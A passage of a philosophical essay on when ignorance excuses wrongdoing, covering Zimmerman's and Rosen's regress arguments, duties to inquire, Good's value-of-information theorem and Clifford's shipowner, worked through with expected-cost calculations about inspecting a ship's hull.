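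The standard for this awareness is high. Rosen requires the person to know the relevant facts, that the act is wrong, and that he should not do it, all things considered. Someone who realises that an act is immoral but thinks that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality still counts as ignorant. Zimmerman adds that the belief must be conscious at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning that a person cannot intend to heed or defy a belief he is not conscious of, so the belief plays no part in his reasons for acting. Clarke identifies one more requirement, which he calls the bridge. The clinician must also have been aware that skipping the check risked leaving her ignorant later.

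Few everyday mistakes have a history like that, so Zimmerman and Levy conclude that people are to blame for ignorant wrongdoing much less often than we think. Zimmerman calls this position "pretty radical", according to a book notice on Philosophy News. He later explained that he had meant the argument to cover only the form of blameworthiness that supposedly justifies punishment. Rosen concludes that even if some people are to blame, nobody can be confident who they are. This is because akrasia looks just like ordinary weakness of will, in which a person judges that he should not do something and then loses confidence in that judgement when the time comes. Cloos (2018), in *Responsibility Beyond Belief*, points out that Rosen's conclusion would undermine one of the main ways people teach each other to behave, because a parent who cannot justifiably judge a child to be at fault should not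 blame him.

Rosen's version is the easier to resist. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, observes that when he eats another bowl of ice cream, he often knows he should not. People who feel guilt or shame during an act usually do not think they are acting well. This evidence is fallible, because people can also feel ashamed of things they do not consider wrong, but it is often good enough. It does not help against Zimmerman and Levy, because someone who never thought of a risk feels no guilt while running it, and the lack of guilt confirms that he was not akratic.

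### Is awareness of a risk enough?

Many philosophers accept most of the argument but deny that a person must consciously believe that an act is wrong to be blameworthy for it. One proposal is to also count beliefs that the person holds but isn't thinking about. In an example of Ishtiyaque Haji's, Tara drinks a third gin and tonic without thinking about whether she should, though she knows that she shouldn't. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. Levy replies that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide on by explicit reasoning, which cannot draw on beliefs they are unaware of. But such beliefs do affect what people do. Someone who goes to the park for a break may also be going because it is pleasant and her friends are usually there, even if she isn't thinking of either reason.

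Alexander Guerrero defends a principle, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", that matters more for ignorance of risk because it changes what the person has to believe to be blamed. If someone knows that she does not know whether an organism has significant moral status, she is to blame for killing it, unless she believes that something of real moral importance compels her to. She need not believe that the killing is wrong, and her uncertainty need not be her own fault.

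A case from Alvarez and Littlejohn supports this idea, although they use it for a different purpose. Your guardian angel looks at your list of ten tasks for the day and tells you that nine are obligatory and one is forbidden. You decline her offer to tell you which is which, and you do all ten. You never believed of any particular task that it was wrong. If you also didn't think it was wrong to turn her down, then you are not to blame on Zimmerman's theory. That is very hard to believe, because you knew that one of the ten was forbidden.

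Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless apply the same thought to forgetting. A person who knowingly risks forgetting an important fact can be to blame for what follows, even if she never judged the risk to be wrong. Philip Robichaud goes further. A driver may think that it would be good to check her brake lights, but not that she must. If she doesn't check, and the lights fail and someone dies, Robichaud thinks she can be to blame. Levy objects that when a person's reasons for a precaution are good but not decisive, trivial features of her surroundings or psychology settle whether she takes it, and we cannot reasonably expect something of her that depends on chance. This objection is too broad, because it would also apply when a person is torn between two options, which some accounts of free will treat as the clearest case of control, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

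A more serious difficulty is saying which risk the person must be aware of. Every shipowner knows that ships sink, so if that knowledge is enough, every owner meets the condition and nobody is excused. If the owner must be aware of the risk of rot in this particular hull, then one who never thought of rot is again excused. Albuquerque (2024), in *Recklessness and Responsibility*, combines the two by requiring that the agent believe at the time that the conduct is risky in some general way, and also be disposed, given other beliefs and perceptions, to believe in the specific risk. An owner who was uneasy about sending out an old ship, and who had seen damp timbers in the hold, could meet both conditions without ever thinking of rot.

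Albuquerque bases this view on the idea that blame requires a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. An agent can be to blame without believing that the risk was unjustified, and the risk counts as being as great as a reasonable person with the agent's evidence would judge it to be. An owner therefore cannot escape blame by having a high tolerance for danger. But someone who realised he was keeping himself ignorant, with no idea that his ignorance could hurt anyone, would not be to blame for the harm.

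### Carelessness, arrogance and Mr Potter

James Montmarquet and FitzPatrick agree that blame for an ordinary act done in ignorance depends on blame for the ignorance, but they deny that the agent must have knowingly done wrong in becoming or staying ignorant. Montmarquet makes his case with an example of Zimmerman's. Perry reaches a burning car and, fearing an explosion, quickly drags Doris out, which paralyses her. Zimmerman admits it is natural to call Perry careless or inconsiderate for not considering that he might do more harm than good. Montmarquet thinks such carelessness is enough for blame. In his view, people owe a certain openness to the truth whether or not they recognise it, and someone who is closed to the need to be open may be to blame for that.

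Montmarquet also claims that people have some direct control over their beliefs because they can control how carefully they form them, much as they can control how carefully they whistle. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas a belief is a state that results from actions, so taking care gives people only indirect control over their beliefs.

FitzPatrick's account does not depend on the outcome of that dispute. His example is Mr Potter, a powerful businessman who considers his ruthless methods "permissibly aggressive" and never thought that he ought to examine his conduct more closely. FitzPatrick holds that Mr Potter is to blame if it was reasonable to expect better of him, given his abilities and social opportunities, and if vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity explain why he did no better. Mr Potter's ignorance is moral, but the account also applies to ignorance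 of facts. For example, a shipowner who refuses to listen to any carpenter who tries to speak to him is to blame for what he does not learn.

Levy objects that Mr Potter does not see his vices as vices. Given what he believes, he is right to dismiss his critics. He would listen to them only by accident, not by reasoning from his own beliefs. FitzPatrick answered in 2017 that the blame may go back to the earlier choices that made Mr Potter arrogant. Levy can then restart the regress by asking whether Mr Potter knew that those choices were wrong.

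Montmarquet's position is more stable, since he denies that the expectation of openness depends on what the person can see. But he and FitzPatrick still have to explain why blame for benighting acts should require less awareness than blame for other acts. A person might skip a survey or sail a rotten ship without realising that it is wrong, and it is hard to see why causing one's own ignorance should make the difference. Their account also explains little about people who are generally careful. It works better for an owner who trusted his ship because that saved him money than for one who simply had other things on his mind.

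### Ill will and indifference

Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert hold that a person is to blame for an act if it shows ill will or too little concern for others. They therefore think a person can be to blame for an act done in ignorance without being to blame for the ignorance.

They mostly have moral ignorance in mind. Rosen holds that an ancient slaveholder who beats his slave is excused if he blamelessly believes he is entitled to. Talbert replies that the beating still expresses the judgement that the slave's interests do not matter, and that it is not unfair to blame someone who knowingly and deliberately hurts another person. Alvarez and Littlejohn add that Zimmerman has given no independent reason for his first premise. People can be to blame for doing wrong without being to blame for every condition they were in when they did it, such as being on planet Earth. Ignorance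 of wrongness would be an exception only if responsibility required a belief about wrongness, which is the point in dispute.

The same approach tends to excuse ignorance of risk. Talbert and Harman think that an act expresses disregard for a danger only if the person was aware of the danger. In Talbert's example, plants turn out to suffer when people walk on them. Someone who walks on them without knowing this expresses no contempt for their suffering, but he does if he keeps walking on them after he finds out, even if he thinks it permissible. By the same reasoning, a shipowner who has never thought of rot has not shown that he considers his sailors' lives unimportant.

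Angela Smith disagrees because she thinks what people forget or fail to notice can show how little they care, so someone who forgets a close friend's birthday may be to blame. Similarly, we could ask whether the owner would have thought of rot at once if his own son had been on board. Talbert answers that forgetfulness is usually poor evidence of what a person values. He cites psychological studies in which people tend to see ill will where there is none, especially when they know that harm resulted.

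The main objection to this approach is that having a bad attitude seems to be different from being to blame for an act. Holly Smith imagines Clara, who dislikes Bonnie but has always kept quiet to protect her own reputation. A psychology teacher hypnotises Clara so that she stops caring about her reputation, and she harshly insults Bonnie's appearance. The insult comes from real ill will, but Smith thinks Clara is not to blame for it, because it reveals too little of her whole moral personality. If Smith is right, showing that an owner cared too little about his crew is not enough to show that he is to blame for their deaths.

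### The dog in the van

None of the explanations so far seems to cover George Sher's case Hot Dog. Alessandra drives to school to collect her children and leaves the family's border collie in the van. It is a hot day, but collecting them has never taken long. This time she spends several hours sorting out a tangle of misbehaviour and unfair punishment, and forgets the dog. When she returns, it is unconscious from the heat. Sher thinks that she is to blame, even though she bore the dog no ill will and there was nothing obviously wrong with leaving it for a few minutes.

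Clarke offers similar cases. Ann, who is sober and driving within the speed limit, has just solved a work problem that has bothered her for days. She misses a stop sign and kills a passenger in another car. Carol, who is considerate and not usually forgetful, leaves her hot plate on and burns down the flat she shares. Clarke contrasts Ann with a lorry driver who hits a child who runs into the road. Nobody could reasonably have expected the lorry driver to prevent the accident, but we do expect drivers to see stop signs.

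On this view, a person can be directly to blame for an act without being aware that it is wrong, if she should and could have been aware of this. "Should" refers to what ought to come to mind, not to a duty to inquire. "Could" refers to ordinary capacities to notice things, remember them and see that they matter. Clarke rests his argument mainly on these capacities rather than on the examples. He argues that it was reasonable to expect Ann to see the sign, unless we are badly wrong about what normal adults can do.

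It is hard to say when someone has such a capacity. Sher asks whether the person would have remembered in a suitable range of similar situations. Suppose, using invented figures, that Alessandra would remember the dog on 99 of 100 ordinary afternoons, but on only 5 of 100 afternoons when the school kept her arguing for hours. She had the capacity if ordinary afternoons are the right comparison, but perhaps not if the difficult ones are. Clarke looks instead at how the person has done on similar past occasions, but this also requires deciding which occasions count as similar.

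Levy's deeper objection is that people do not remember things at will, so expecting Alessandra to remember is expecting something that depends on chance. Sher responds by dropping the requirement of control. He thinks it is enough that the lapse came from the features that make Alessandra who she is, such as her concern for her children. But this comes close to blaming her merely for causing it. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, who write on negligence in criminal law, object that it is unclear why a lapse should deserve blame just because the mind that produced it also produces the person's choices.

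Fernando Rudy-Hiller revised his capacity view in 2019 in response to such worries. He now holds that a person is to blame for forgetting something only if she was also aware of the risk of forgetting it and knew how to prevent that. The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates this with Frank, who learns halfway through cooking that his guests cannot eat gluten. While changing the menu and hosting his guests, he forgets the stove, which starts a fire. Frank has never faced this situation before and does not realise that he is likelier than usual to forget, so on this view he is not to blame. The revision brings the capacity view close to the view that awareness of risk is enough.

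Levy and Talbert think intuitions about cases like Alessandra's are untrustworthy, because people infer a lack of concern from the bad result. Samuel Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that when people judge responsibility for forgetting, they consider mainly whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and give less weight to how much she seemed to care. This is good evidence that the capacity view describes how people ordinarily blame each other, but they could still be wrong to blame each other that way.

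### How specific must the earlier foresight have been?

Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, thinks that giving up tracing would be too drastic, since a drunk driver's responsibility for running someone over is hard to explain without it. But anyone who uses tracing has to say how much of the later harm the person must have been able to foresee. Manuel Vargas states the usual condition, that the outcome must have been reasonably foreseeable for the agent at some suitable earlier time. He argues that this condition is not met in many cases where people seem responsible.

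Jeff is a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a rude and insensitive way. He does not notice his rudeness, because he has been a jerk for decades. At fifteen he decided that jerks did better with girls, so he set out to become one and succeeded. No fifteen-year-old could reasonably have foreseen that this would one day lead him to humiliate employees he was laying off, yet Jeff seems responsible for humiliating them.

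John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly at some point, and that this is enough even if he did not foresee the particular event. This is plausible in ordinary cases. For example, a teacher who knowingly fails to prepare a lesson can be responsible for giving a wrong answer even if she did not foresee the question. But the reply needs a limit, because almost anyone can foresee that an act might lead to something bad.

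Suppose the shipowner stopped reading trade papers ten years ago. He could not then have foreseen anything about this ship, which may not have been built yet. If he realised that he might miss warnings about the safety of ships, the loss of this ship is the kind of harm he foresaw. But if he realised only that he would be less well informed, it is doubtful that he foresaw anything relevant.

Philosophers also disagree about how likely the harm must have seemed to the agent. Zimmerman requires only that the agent believed the harm had some chance of happening if they performed the benighting act. Nelkin and Rickless, among others, require the agent to have foreseen that the act would make the harm more likely. Their condition is better. Ships sometimes sink no matter how much their owners read, so the mere possibility of a sinking gave the owner no reason to keep reading.

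Another question is whether the agent must have foreseen the harm or whether it only had to be foreseeable. Daniel Miller argues that the more lenient test, foreseeability, is inconsistent with the claim that blameless ignorance always excuses. A person can blamelessly fail to foresee something that was foreseeable. If blameless ignorance excuses, he is not to blame for the result, but the foreseeability test can imply that he is. One could avoid this by calling a harm "reasonably foreseeable" only when the agent would be to blame for missing it. But then foreseeability no longer explains the blame, because one must first decide whether he is to blame for missing the harm.

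### Does culpable ignorance excuse in part?

Even if the owner is to blame for his ignorance, he might be less to blame for the voyage than someone who knew about the rot. Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, distinguishes three positions. On the Conservative position, culpable ignorance is no excuse. On the Moderate position, it is a partial excuse. On the Liberal position, it is a full excuse for the later act, so the person is to blame only for the benighting act. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance is not a full excuse.

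Suppose the owner thinks in March that there is one chance in ten that the hull is rotten. He knows he ought to have it inspected but decides not to bother. By June he has forgotten his doubt, and he sends the ship out. In March he accepted a 0.04 probability of a sinking, whereas an owner who sailed knowing the hull was rotten would have accepted a probability of 0.4. It seems wrong to blame the two owners equally, which counts against the Conservative position.

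Choosing between the other two positions is harder. Imagine another owner who makes the same decision in March but happens to sell the ship for scrap in May. On the Liberal position, the two men are equally to blame, because they knowingly did the same thing and what happened afterwards was luck. On the Moderate position, the man who sailed is to blame for something more. Either way, the beliefs he had in March are a better measure of his fault than those he had in June, because otherwise he could reduce his blame just by forgetting.

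### The owner who never thought of rot

An owner who puts the chance of rot at 0.002 has at least considered it. Suppose instead that the owner never thought of rot, so his world model contains no probability for it. He is sincere, and he made every inquiry he thought he had a duty to make.

| View | Is he to blame for the voyage? |
|---|---|
| Regress argument (Zimmerman, Levy) | No, since his ignorance does not go back to a knowing wrong |
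| Awareness of risk | Only if he thought the voyage risky in some more general way and, on the combined version, his other beliefs and perceptions would readily have led him to think of rot |
| Epistemic vice (Montmarquet, FitzPatrick) | Only if a fault such as laziness or incuriosity explains why he never thought of it |
| Ill will, with awareness of the facts (Harman, Talbert) | No, since he did not know of the danger |
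| Ill will, without awareness of the facts (Angela Smith) | Only if his failure to think of rot shows that he cared too little about the crew |
| Unused capacity (Sher) | Yes, if he should have thought of it and could have |
| Unused capacity with awareness of risk (Rudy-Hiller, 2019) | Only if he knew that he might overlook something and knew how to guard against it |

Most of these answers depend on facts about the owner that "he never thought of rot" doesn't tell us. A man who has owned ships for twenty years knows that old ones rot in places nobody can see from the quay, even if he didn't think of it that week. It is fair to blame him because he knew enough to have the ship inspected, and the regress argument is wrong to require that he also told himself he was doing wrong. A man who inherited the ship last week and knows nothing of the sea is much harder to blame. He may never have knowingly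 run any risk, so whether he is to blame depends on how much a new owner must find out before sending a crew to sea.

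## How much must an agent find out before acting?

If the man who inherited a ship last week is at fault for sending it out without a survey, he is at fault because he failed in a duty to inquire. Gideon Rosen calls such duties "procedural epistemic obligations". *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione 2021) gives the example of a driver backing up to park, who ought to make sure that nobody is standing behind the car.

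A driver ought to look because he ought not to run people over. Deriving duties to inquire from other duties in this way limits what an agent must find out. Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, imagines Bob, whose factory releases large amounts of waste. Bob must find out whether the waste makes his neighbours ill, because harming people is wrong, but he need not learn anything about the Mexican-American War. More general duties to inquire are less helpful. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), a duty to question all one's beliefs seems to be poor advice, and a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree is too vague to guide anyone.

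The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes duties of inquiry from *norms of awareness*. A duty of inquiry requires an activity, such as looking behind the car, while a norm of awareness requires a state of mind, such as realising that a child is there. A tired driver can look and still fail to take in what he sees. Alessandra, who left her dog in the hot van, already knew where the dog was, so if she broke a norm, it was a norm of awareness. People cannot notice things at will, as they can look, so Randolph Clarke treats norms of awareness only as standards for calling a lapse faulty. Fernando Rudy-Hiller thinks people control their awareness well enough to have real obligations to notice things. Duties of inquiry avoid this dispute, since hiring a surveyor is an ordinary act, but under the regress argument it still matters whether the owner knew that he ought to hire one.

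### Smith's objection to duties based on belief

If you have to meet a friend at the airport at 9.30 and will be late unless you leave home by 8.45, you have a *derivative* duty to leave by 8.45. Holly Smith explains the duty of inquiry in the same way. If duties depend on the facts, a person has a derivative duty to acquire information when doing so would lead her to best fulfil her other duties later. The owner of a rotten ship ought to have it inspected because he would then repair it. Oddly, the owner of a sound ship has no such duty, however alarming the ship looks, because an inspection would change nothing.

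Theories that base duties on the agent's beliefs have a different problem. In *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, Smith (2014) considers it fatal to H. A. Prichard's and W. D. Ross's versions. On these theories, for example, a person's duty is to do what she *believes* is keeping her promises, whether or not it is. Swenson (2016) sets out Smith's main case and replies to it in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*.

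Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay off an employee. Justice requires her to choose the one she believes is least productive. If she has no belief about that, she must choose the one she believes is newest, who is Max. She could find out who is least productive, and she would then have a duty to lay off that person. Otherwise, she will have a duty to lay off Max. She will do her duty either way, so it is unclear why she must find out.

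One answer is that the first duty is weightier, so Claire should take it on. Smith tests this with a case in which Kate emails Devon to ask him to look after her cat next week, and Fred emails to ask him to look after Fred's goldfish. Each can find someone just as good if Devon declines. A promise to Kate would be weightier, because breaking it would be worse, but that gives Devon no reason to promise Kate rather than Fred. Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative value but keeping one has no positive value as such. She thinks the same holds for duties that people create by acquiring information. Whichever duty Claire creates, fulfilling it has zero value, so the theory gives her no reason to find anything out.

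Swenson accepts this about Devon but not about Claire. It is regrettable if Claire lays off Max because she never checked, but not if Devon looks after the goldfish. Swenson explains the difference by distinguishing an ideal from the next best thing. The ideal of justice in layoffs is to dismiss the person one believes is least productive, and dismissing the newest employee only approximates it. The ideal of promising is to keep whatever promises one has made, which Devon achieves with either pet. Other things being equal, an act that comes closer to the relevant ideal has more value, so Claire ought to find out.

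Swenson extends the reply to people who would be freer if they stayed ignorant. In one example, Daisy's daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy researches clinics, she will learn that the best one is far away, and she will have to break a promise to give a lecture. If she does no research, she may use the local clinic and give the lecture. Swenson thinks she must do the research, because in her situation getting the best care for her child is a more important ideal than keeping promises.

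These verdicts are right, but Swenson partly relies on what he is trying to explain. He identifies an ideal by asking what would be regrettable, and he treats the existence of a duty to inquire as evidence that failing to inquire is regrettable. He admits that his principles may reveal the right values without explaining them. Claire and Daisy also know that they are ignorant and that inquiry would help. The principle Smith formulates for belief-based theories gives a person a derivative duty to gather information only if she believes that doing so would lead her to do better. By contrast, an owner who is sure his hull is sound believes he would sail whether he looked or not, so he has no such duty under this principle.

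We need probabilities to say how sure an agent must be before acting. In *The Problem of Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) argues that theories of duty can use decision theory to work out how much a piece of information matters morally, and that this compares well with Swenson's approach.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose the shipowner can pay 10 (in thousands of pounds, as before) for an inspection by a surveyor who never makes mistakes, and then repair the ship only if it has rot. Let *r* be the probability of rot, which the earlier calculation called *p*. The owner pays 10 for the inspection and another 200 with probability *r*, so inspecting has an expected cost of 10 + 200*r*. Sailing without inspecting or repairing has an expected cost of 4,000*r*, and repairing without inspecting costs 200.

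| Standard | *r* | Inspect first | Repair at once | Sail | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs | 0.002 | 10.4 | 200 | 8 | Sail |
| The agent's evidence | 0.03 | 16 | 200 | 120 | Inspect |
| The evidence he should have had | 0.1 | 30 | 200 | 400 | Inspect |
| The best knowledge available to anyone | 0.3 | 70 | 200 | 1,200 | Inspect |
| The facts | 1 | 210 | 200 | 4,000 | Repair |

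At *r* = 0.03, sailing is still better than repairing the ship without inspecting it, but inspecting it costs far less than either. An owner who argues that the odds did not justify repairs may be right and still have no defence, because the same odds justified an inspection.

Inspecting is cheaper than sailing when 10 + 200*r* is less than 4,000*r*, that is, when *r* is above 10/3,800, or about 0.0026. The owner who believes that the probability is 0.002 is just below this threshold, so by his own estimate he should not pay for an inspection, and he never gets the information that would correct that estimate. If people had to inquire only when their own beliefs made inquiry worthwhile, the most overconfident owners would have the weakest duty to inquire.

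Holding agents to the actual facts also fails to settle how much they must find out, because that question arises only for people who are uncertain. Someone who knew the state of a ship's hull would either repair it or sail, and would never pay for an inspection.

Real surveyors miss things, so an owner may also have to decide when to stop looking. Suppose that each survey costs 10, detects rot four times out of five, and never reports rot in a sound hull, and that surveyors' misses are independent of one another. An owner starts with a probability of rot of *r* = 0.1 and gets a clean report. Before the survey, the chance that the hull was rotten and the surveyor would miss it was 0.02, and the chance that it was sound was 0.9, so *r* falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. Sailing now has an expected cost of 87, against 31 for getting one more survey and acting on it. After a second clean report,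 the figures are about 18 and 14, so a third survey is just worth having. After a third clean report, sailing has an expected cost of less than 4, while another survey would cost 10. He can then sail, and if the hull is rotten after all, he has a good excuse.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved a general result about such choices. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains. A horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and a lot of other information. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, and the puzzle is why anyone should prefer to bet according to the second. The same question arises for the ship, since 0.03 may be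 correct relative to the owner's papers, and 0.1 correct relative to those papers and what others in the trade know.

Good's answer concerns what the figures are for. Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts *A*ⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses *H*ᵢ is true, and that *u*ᵢⱼ is the utility of *A*ⱼ if *H*ᵢ is true. If she chooses now, the best expected utility she can get is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

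If she first makes a free observation, whose possible results are *E*ₖ, she can choose the best act for each result. Her expected utility is then

Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(*H*ᵢ | *E*ₖ) *u*ᵢⱼ.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because an agent who has made the observation can still choose the act she would have chosen without it, whatever the result, and she switches only when another act looks better. The second quantity is larger unless one act would be best whatever she saw. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

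A free inspection would reduce the owner's expected cost from 200 to 20 at *r* = 0.1, and from 8 to 0.4 at *r* = 0.002. Even the overconfident owner ought, by his own estimate of the risk, to accept a free inspection, or one that costs up to 7.6. If he turns down a free one, either he is not choosing by expected value or he sees some cost in knowing. According to the lore of Bayesian decision theory, as Wheeler describes it, apparent exceptions to Good's result involve a hidden cost of learning. An owner who would have to pay for repairs but not for drowned sailors has such a cost, and liability rules can change it.

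The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and revises her probabilities by *conditionalisation*, which means that when she learns *E*ₖ, her new probability for each hypothesis is the one she already gave it on the supposition that *E*ₖ is true. She must also expect to keep doing both after the observation. The observation must use up none of her money, time or other resources, and it must not affect anything that determines whether her acts succeed. Drilling holes in the hull to look for rot would break this last condition. Good also assumed that the agent becomes certain of what she has observed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, removed that assumption, so the result also covers an owner who glimpses the timbers in bad light and isn't sure what he saw.

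Good's theorem concerns expected utility, which the agent works out from the probabilities she has beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee that information will actually help. An honest surveyor can be wrong and talk an owner out of a repair that he would otherwise have made. An owner who is certain that there is no rot expects to gain nothing from even a free inspection. He may accept it, but the theorem gives him no reason to. It gives even less guidance to an owner who has never thought of rot, because he has no probability to put into the formula.

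Good's result also covers evidence that people have but haven't looked at. He suggested treating such evidence as a record, so that consulting it is an observation like any other. The shipowner's unread papers are such a record. Reading them would have made no difference when his only choices were to sail or repair. If he could also have had the hull inspected, reading them would have led him to do so, and the inspection would have found the rot. In that case, by Aquinas's test, his ignorance of what was in his own desk caused the voyage.

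### What others are entitled to expect

The owner's beliefs are too lenient a standard for deciding how much he must find out, and a standard based on all the facts leaves him nothing to find out. Using the evidence he should have had is circular, because he should have had the evidence from the trade only if he ought to have asked for it, which is what the standard is meant to decide. Using the evidence he actually has avoids this circularity, and that evidence is already enough to require him to inspect the hull. But this depends on his having useful papers. A man who inherited his ship last week may have none, and an owner who throws his papers away should not be allowed to find out less as a result.

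Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, starts from other people instead. He holds that a person should have known some fact if three conditions are met:

1. Someone else has, or would have, a legitimate expectation about what she knows.
2. She can satisfy that expectation only if she knows the fact.
3. She does not know it.

Goldberg expects little disagreement about this principle. His controversial claim is that a person can meet all three conditions even when her evidence puts her in no position to know the fact. Suppose a doctor stopped reading medical journals five years ago and prescribes a drug that researchers have since found to be dangerous. Nothing in her evidence suggests the danger, but she should have known about it because patients are entitled to expect doctors to keep up with research.

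Professions fit this account well because they come with fairly definite expectations. *Normative expectations in epistemology* (Goldberg 2021) also lists expectations that someone has finished an inquiry or consulted experts, and the expectations of institutions and friends. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Goldberg's book *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, these expectations concern only how people form, keep and revise their beliefs, not their conduct in general.

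On this account, the new owner's ignorance of the sea does not excuse him. Sailors who sign on are entitled to expect the ship's owner to know how likely a hull of that age is to be rotten, however he acquired the ship. The account explains why a passenger has no duty to know this. It also gives the figure of 0.1 without circular reasoning, because the sailors' entitlement determines what the owner should have known.

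In *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, Mona Simion objects that if legitimate expectations depend on social norms, bad norms can determine what people should have known. Suppose the shipowners in some port customarily never ask about old hulls, and the sailors no longer expect them to. If custom sets the standard, the owners aren't required to find out anything about the hulls, and the sailors are less protected because they stopped expecting the owners to ask. Simion also rejects the view, which she finds in Richard Feldman's work, that the failure to find out is a moral one. She thinks this view gives the wrong verdict in some cases and cannot accommodate the epistemic conditions that most philosophers place on moral blame.

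Goldberg can answer the first objection by stressing the word "legitimate". The sailors are entitled to expect the owner to know about the hull because their lives depend on it, whatever the custom of the port. This answer is close to the moral reading. Simion is asking what makes someone a bad *believer*, and the moral reading may be a mistake for that purpose. It is less of a problem when asking what the owner had to do before putting a crew at risk, which is already a moral question. But Goldberg's account then explains less than it seemed to, because we can't say what the crew are entitled to expect until we know how much care the owner owes them.

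*Evidentialists* think that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence the believer has. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* presents Goldberg's argument as a recent version of a familiar objection to their view, and quotes Feldman and Earl Conee from 1985: "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions." An evidentialist can say that the owner's estimate of 0.03 was justified, because it fitted his papers, and that he was still wrong not to ask further. His fault would be a practical or moral one, in what he did rather than what he believed.

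Flores and Woodard reply that there are also purely epistemic norms on gathering evidence. They argue that gathering evidence is not importantly different from responding to evidence one already has, and that people do criticise each other as thinkers for gathering it badly. For example, one might criticise a man who reads only one newspaper even if he never acts on what he reads. If they are right, the owner is at fault both as a thinker and as a person responsible for a crew, whereas evidentialists recognise only the second fault. On either view he ought to have asked, so even an evidentialist who considers his belief justified cannot use it to excuse the voyage.

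### Time, cost and ability

Everyone could always find out more, but Vanderheiden (2016), in *The Obligation to Know*, argues that the obligation to do so is limited. People can take in only so much information, so they cannot respond to every cry for help. They still may not refuse to listen, and they must inform themselves about their part in harmful social practices.

Hartford doubts that anyone can draw the right limit on how much an agent must find out. Most philosophers agree that ignorance is harder to excuse when the information was easy to get. Hartford compares Gwen Bradford's example of Samuel, who buys vegetables that slaves have harvested, with the potatoes that prisoners grew under brutal conditions at Bethal, in apartheid South Africa. A widely publicised boycott drew attention to those conditions in 1959, so we would judge someone who bought the potatoes in ignorance in 1960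 more harshly than someone who did so in 1958. But the internet has made a vast amount of information as easy to get as the news of that boycott. A person could look up almost any single piece of it in minutes, but nobody could look up all of it. Hartford thinks that any rule strict enough to condemn particular cases of ignorance will demand far too much overall, and that any rule that is bearable overall will excuse too much in particular cases.

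She considers several ways to limit the duty of inquiry. One is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but most people could inform themselves much better than they do. Another is that more important duties take priority, as when a doctor leaves her journals unread during an epidemic. This is right about the doctor, but little of what fills an ordinary day is more important than finding out whether one is harming people. Keeping up with what everyone is talking about is not enough either, because the news gives more coverage to sensational and unusual events than to constant suffering.

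The calculation for the ship suggests a partial answer. An agent gives up little by spending one hour a day on inquiry, but a tenth hour would take the place of sleep, work or a more useful inquiry. If she takes this into account, she will begin with the inquiries most likely to prevent serious harm and stop well before they take over her life. Even if she could easily have made any one of a thousand inquiries, it doesn't follow that she ought to have made them all. Alexander Guerrero's principle, that people must inquire more carefully when more is morally at stake, leads to a similar order of priority.

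Hartford replies that people often don't know what is at stake. Samuel cannot rank an inquiry into his vegetables if it has never occurred to him that anything is wrong with them. She calls this *deep ignorance* and argues that people must make some effort to discover which of their activities have any moral stakes. No one can calculate exactly how much effort is required, because that would take probabilities for dangers the person has not thought of.

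This is a serious problem for shoppers, who are remotely connected with thousands of possible harms. It is less serious for someone with a definite role, such as a shipowner, who has a few ships and knows that people drown when ships sink. Even if he has never heard of rot, he can see that he should ask someone who knows ships what could go wrong with his. If he cannot judge the answers, he can pay a surveyor who can.

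Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the agent could have waited. Smith notes that people often can and should put off a moral decision until they have better information, and compares this with the view that the United States should not have gone to war in Iraq in 2003 before its army was better prepared. An owner who cannot get a surveyor before Friday's tide can keep the ship in port. If the ship is carrying medicine to a town with an epidemic, more people may die from the delay than the voyage would put at risk, and he may have to sail with the information he has. Perry, who pulled Doris from a car that he feared would explode, had no time for a careful examination. At most, he could have asked himself whether moving her might make things worse.

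## Does it excuse an agent to have believed what suited them?

The running example borrows its ship from a story that the English mathematician W. K. Clifford invented for a paper first presented to the Metaphysical Society, a Victorian discussion club. The shipowner in Clifford's story had time to have the ship examined, but he used it to talk himself out of doing so. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, the version of the paper published in 1877 caused considerable controversy.

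### Clifford's shipowner

Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, describes a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy. This makes him unhappy, and he thinks that perhaps he ought to have it overhauled, at great expense. Before the ship sails, he overcomes his doubts by telling himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect families looking for a better life, and that suspecting builders and contractors of dishonesty is ungenerous. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

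Clifford holds that the shipowner is guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

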